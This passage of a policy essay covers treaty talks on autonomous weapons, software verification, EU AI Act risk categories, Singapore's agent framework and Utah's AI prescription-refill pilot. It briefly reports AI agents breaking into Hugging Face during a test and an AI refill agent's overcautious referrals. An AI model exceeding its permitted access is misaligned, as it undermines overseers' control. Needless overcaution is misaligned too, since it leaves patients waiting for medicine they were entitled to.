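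The report went to a review conference of the CCW in Geneva, which opened on 16 November. Many countries there wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. By midweek, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The main proposal was to negotiate a protocol, a binding addition to the convention, by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate it within a year, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

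Russia and the US opposed a mandate for binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Supporters of a treaty therefore kept weakening their proposal to win the two countries over. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. The "protocol" became "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. By around 2 a.m., the proposal was to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open. Russia reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" and to "negotiate". By 3.30 a.m., the first phrase was gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

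On 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. Its president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that the process should work out which weapons existing law forbids and which ones states can regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). But the members have not agreed whether the instrument will be binding, whether it will contain any prohibitions, or whether these would cover weapons that target people. The experts' definition is also provisional.

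Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". The critics have the better case, because the countries that refused to "negotiate" can also block whatever the others work out. Still, the mandate keeps the US and Russia in the talks, and the experts' text gives everyone a starting point.

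Løvold concludes that countries serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions negotiated treaties this way in 1997 and 2008, when consensus proved impossible. But the US, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard and pressure other countries, but it wouldn't bind those that refused to join.

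The US and China also discussed human control that month, when Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to China, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither wording limits which tasks a weapon may do. An officer is involved in the decision whether they send a Harpy to search for radars for several hours or approve a target after 20 seconds.

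### Can outsiders check what a weapon is for?

Even a binding limit is weaker if nobody can tell whether an army is obeying it. An inspector who opens a small drone will find a camera, a computer and an explosive. The same parts could belong to a drone that a pilot steers all the way, one that follows a target its pilot has selected, or one that selects its own. The difference is in the software, which the owner can replace without leaving a mark on the drone.

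The US directive requires a new senior review when a weapon is substantially changed, and this rule covers changes to its algorithms, so the Pentagon already accepts that new software can amount to a new task. The directive also requires the military to show that it can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. This makes the weapon safer to use but harder to inspect, because a drone that could recognise only tanks on the day of an inspection might be able to recognise people a day later.

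This makes it hard to choose a definition that outsiders can enforce. A rule based on capability, as in the UN text, at least lets inspectors test the weapon, whereas a rule based on purpose requires them to find out what an army intends. But a software update could enable almost any armed drone with a camera and a good enough computer to select targets. A treaty that counted potential capability would therefore cover most modern drones, while one that counted only installed software would miss an update held back for wartime.

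Inspectors would learn more from the software itself, but states have good reason to keep it secret, because an enemy could use it to work out how to fool the weapon. Turkey said in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

A partial solution is to record a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. An army could deposit the fingerprint without revealing the program, and inspectors could later check whether a weapon's software still matched it. But a match would show only that the software was unchanged, not that it was harmless. The army would also have to give inspectors access to its weapons and provide a new fingerprint after every legitimate update.

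Physical limits are easier to check. A drone can't fly longer than its battery lasts, whatever its software does, and it can't make more attacks than it has warheads. But these limits may be very loose. A drone that flies at 20 metres a second for ten minutes can travel 12 kilometres, so it could attack anywhere in an area of about 450 square kilometres. A commander who promises to keep it within one field is relying on software again. The commander also can't use the drone's physical limits to determine whether there are civilians in the field.

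Evidence from real attacks can fill some of the gaps, as the unencrypted computers in Zaporizhzhia did, but only if armies leave it behind. The records the Senate committee wants would be much better evidence, but the Pentagon would hold them. Congress could demand to see them, while another country would have to trust the Pentagon's account of what they contained.

A ban can still be worth having when outsiders can't verify it. The ICRC notes that countries banned blinding laser weapons before they were widely used, and argues that clear rules would also spare developers costly redesigns. Military lawyers and engineers in a country that intends to comply would know what not to build. The ICRC also counts the ban on biological weapons as a success, but that treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining in 1975.

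## How do civilian rules sort tasks?

Civilian regulators can demand a company's records, fine it or withdraw its permit, powers that treaty inspectors lack. But they also have to choose whether to classify a system by what it can do or by its purpose. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, mostly classifies by purpose, but sets separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models.

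The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them, so it does not cover a military drone's targeting software. The Act would apply if a police force used the same software to find suspects in a crowd.

### The EU's list of uses

The Act bans a few uses, including some forms of social scoring, and imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The others are for uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas.

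| Area | Examples of high-risk uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety functions in road traffic or in water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
| Education | Deciding admissions; marking work; detecting cheating in exams |
| Employment | Filtering job applications; deciding on promotion or dismissal |
| Essential services | Deciding who gets public benefits; credit scoring; pricing life and health insurance; prioritising emergency calls |
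| Law enforcement | Judging how reliable evidence is; assessing the risk that somebody will offend |
| Migration and borders | Helping to examine asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges interpret facts and law; influencing how people vote |

The Act's list includes an agent that decides whether a person is creditworthy, but not one that pays a company's invoices, even if one mistake could cost $20,000. This fits the Act's aim of protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so the list covers many of the losses that an operator ignores when it counts only its own costs.

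### Narrow procedural tasks

Article 6(3) makes an exception for a system in one of these areas if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a "narrow procedural task", such as sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicate applications.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a letter.
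- It looks for patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing or influencing the original judgment unless a person properly reviews the result.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating the documents.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or performance at work.

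Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications for 12 jobs. An agent sorts the applications into folders by job number, and a recruiter then reads every one. The agent works in a high-risk area, but its task is procedural and it does not evaluate applicants, so its provider can treat it as exempt after documenting the reasons.

A second agent ranks the applications in each folder by how well each applicant would probably do the job. It is high-risk because it profiles them. It is still high-risk if the employer calls the ranking "preparation" or has a recruiter make the final choice.

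"Narrow" therefore means something different here from having a limited goal. Producing a credit score is a limited task, but it can decide whether somebody gets a home. The exception could also exempt some harmful sorting. If the first agent puts an application in the folder for the wrong job and the recruiter rejects it for lacking that job's qualifications, the applicant loses the one they applied for because of a filing error. Providers first classify their own systems, so a regulator may discover a doubtful classification only after somebody complains.

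### Oversight from 2027

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its results, stay aware of automation bias, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities.

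For most other uses, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. It also sets no minimum review time and no share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A recruiter who can reject a ranking might satisfy much of the article on paper while accepting every ranking, and evidence on automation bias suggests that some would.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Annex III duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments delaying them had come into force by late July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Because regulators have not yet enforced these duties, it is hard to predict how broadly they will interpret "narrow procedural task".

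### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes its four parts as limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls and helping users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

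The framework advises organisations to consider how much error a task tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. According to the framework, complex tasks and greater autonomy make failure more likely. It recommends checkpoints where the agent waits for a person's approval, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions. It also recommends making approval requests easy to understand and auditing whether the oversight works.

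Singapore's factors and the EU's list can lead to different conclusions about the same work. The payment agent isn't high-risk in the EU but would have a checkpoint in Singapore. The ranking agent is high-risk in the EU, but it only reads files, so a company in Singapore that looked mainly at access and reversibility might not add a checkpoint. The framework's question about error tolerance should prevent this if the company counts errors that hurt applicants.

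NIST, the US standards agency, started an initiative on standards for agents in early 2026, with an emphasis on security and on how agents identify themselves. The UK's data protection regulator published a report on agents in January, stressing that organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal data. Neither provides a general method for deciding which tasks to delegate.

### Utah's prescription refills

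Utah has permitted companies to use AI for particular medical tasks, starting with Doctronic, whose AI agent renews prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. State and federal law don't normally let AI handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own rules and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it wouldn't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

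A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The agent checks the prescription against a national database and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refers the case to a doctor. It can't start a new medicine or change a dose.

Utah's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the state began with refills because "the task is narrow and the safety question is easy to state plainly". They add that, as a general rule, the state is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

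The original list had 192 drugs, including vitamin D, blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. It excluded controlled substances, and the state later removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache tablets. The agent's task is much the same for every drug, but the harm from an error depends on the drug. Renewing vitamin D by mistake will rarely hurt anyone, but renewing a blood thinner for a patient who should have stopped taking it could cause fatal bleeding.

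Under the original agreement, a doctor had to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review every decision after it was made, and from then on they would review 5–10% of renewals each month. But 250 patients with one renewal each would average little more than one renewal per drug. The state has since changed the rule. The agent can now send renewals for a group of medicines straight to a pharmacy only after 250 prescriptions in that group have been filled and the state has given its approval.

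This is a clear improvement, because a good record with allergy tablets no longer counts towards blood thinners. But 250 renewals is still a small sample. Even with no errors among them, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%.

### What the doctors objected to

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started and, in a letter of 20 April, called for it to be suspended immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a clinical judgment about doses, side effects and whether the medicine still works, and that patients who skip this review may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, similarly told Fortune (2026) that medicine also involves "judgment, context, and accountability".

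The company and the board disagree about what the task is. In its proposal, Doctronic called refills "repetitive administrative tasks" and argued that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, an agent that asks about side effects every time may be more careful than current practice. But the board is right that a yes-or-no answer doesn't make the decision simple. A patient may not know that their kidneys are getting worse, and finding out takes a blood test.

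The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that doctors were still reviewing every refill. The state later formed a working group with the board, and the pilot continued.

In the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and either that doctor or a second one agreed with 97%. Reviewers considered 31% of the agent's referrals to a doctor overcautious.

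For every 1,000 requests, this means 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and neither doctor would agree with about 22. About 87 other patients would have to wait for a doctor when they could have had a renewal at once.

The method behind the 97% figure favors the agent. The second doctor looked at cases where the first had asked for more information, which could only raise the score. It seems no second doctor checked the renewals the first had approved, which might have lowered it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and may have been inclined to accept the agent's recommendations, though the state has begun an independent review. Some disagreement is normal, however. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other.

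About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A doctor authorised every renewal, so this is reassuring about the agent and a doctor together but is little evidence of how safe the agent is alone. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system. The state thought its safeguards would protect typical users, but that assessment doesn't cover people trying to get medicine improperly.

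The state didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits either. Doctronic's case depends on those benefits, because patients who can't get a refill may stop taking medicine they need. A fair trial would compare the harm from wrong renewals with the harm from missed ones. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase and hadn't measured either harm well.

### Who answers for a wrong refill

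Every refill carries the name of a licensed doctor. Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic doctor will remain the named prescriber in the later phases, when the agent decides independently. Patients keep the right to sue, and the state requires companies either to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to set aside their own money for claims.

The arrangement is weaker on professional discipline. In the signed agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several conduct rules against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the agent, although the state's public answers say that the licensing standards for the responsible doctors are "untouched". The doctor's name still helps a patient find somebody to sue, but the doctor faces less risk of discipline from the licensing division.

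Courts haven't settled how to divide the blame for an injury, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet", the law professor Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She considers most of the drugs low-risk and worries more about scope creep, in which approval for one use soon leads to a much larger role for AI.

The programme is growing. Utah has approved two more companies for refills, and in October 2026 it allowed Nolla Health's AI to write first-time prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state had about 40 more proposals to evaluate when it prepared its slides for the board.

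So far, the state has tightened the conditions as the tasks have become riskier. Nolla's system may prescribe only certain creams and gels, and only to adults with milder acne. Two independent doctors must approve each early prescription. Doctors can switch to reviewing prescriptions after they are issued only once the AI has agreed with doctors at least 95% of the time and caught every case that its rules exclude. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of that threshold, although the two figures come from different tasks.

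### When the purpose changes

The EU's list and Utah's permits both depend on somebody stating what a system is for. But a user can change what a general-purpose agent is used for with one sentence. If the recruiter whose agent sorts applications into folders adds, "and tell me which five look strongest", the agent begins profiling applicants without anyone buying or installing anything.

Article 25 of the AI Act covers this case. An organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. But the recruiter probably won't know that, and a regulator has no new product to inspect. Utah has an easier job because its agreement with Doctronic covers a single service, bars the company from using the waiver for anything else and requires monthly reports.

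An agent can also exceed its purpose without any new instruction, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, addresses this by requiring a model to fail a task rather than break a rule. That is the right priority for a narrow task, where failing usually does less harm than improvising. But it works only to the extent that training makes models comply, and it wouldn't stop the recruiter's agent from ranking people if no rule forbade it.

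### Permits, permissions, reports and liability

A regulator can license an agent for a particular operating domain, much as California approves driverless cars for particular roads, speeds and weather. Utah's drug lists and age limits work similarly. The permit then covers only what the company has evidence for, and a company that wants to expand has to collect more. This approach suits tasks that are dangerous, common and easy to describe. It would be impractical for ordinary office work, because people give agents thousands of new tasks a day and no regulator could review them all.

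Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't require predicting what users will ask for. If a pharmacy's own software rejects any AI renewal for a drug that isn't on the list, the limit holds whatever the agent does, like a bank's cap on payments. But permissions control actions better than purposes. An agent has to read job applications whether it is sorting or ranking them, so a limit on access that allows one task also allows the other. An allowed action can also be wrong, such as renewing a blood thinner for a patient who should have stopped taking it.

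Incident reports can reveal uses and errors that nobody foresaw. Utah requires companies in its treatment pilots to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which doctors go back to reviewing every case. A fast response is especially valuable when every copy of an agent makes the same error. The AI Act generally gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases. Reporting depends on somebody noticing the harm. A patient will probably tell a doctor about a violent reaction to a drug, but may spend a year on a medicine that no longer works without ever connecting it with the agent.

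Liability has the widest reach, since it can apply to uses that no regulator has anticipated, and it gives operators a reason to consider other people's losses. Insurance helps ensure that a small company can pay. An EU directive covering products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects even without negligence. It covers injuries, damaged property and some lost data, so a rejected job applicant would need to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination.

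Enforced permissions are the best place to start for agents that make payments or write prescriptions, because they can block many harmful actions before they happen. They offer much less protection against agents that judge people, because the harm comes from a decision based on information the agent was allowed to read. People affected by such decisions have to be able to challenge them. Once its high-risk duties apply, the AI Act will require employers to tell applicants that they are using a high-risk system, and will give people a right to an explanation of some decisions. But a recruiter who doesn't realise that one added sentence has made the filing agent high-risk won't tell applicants, who then won't know there is anything to challenge.
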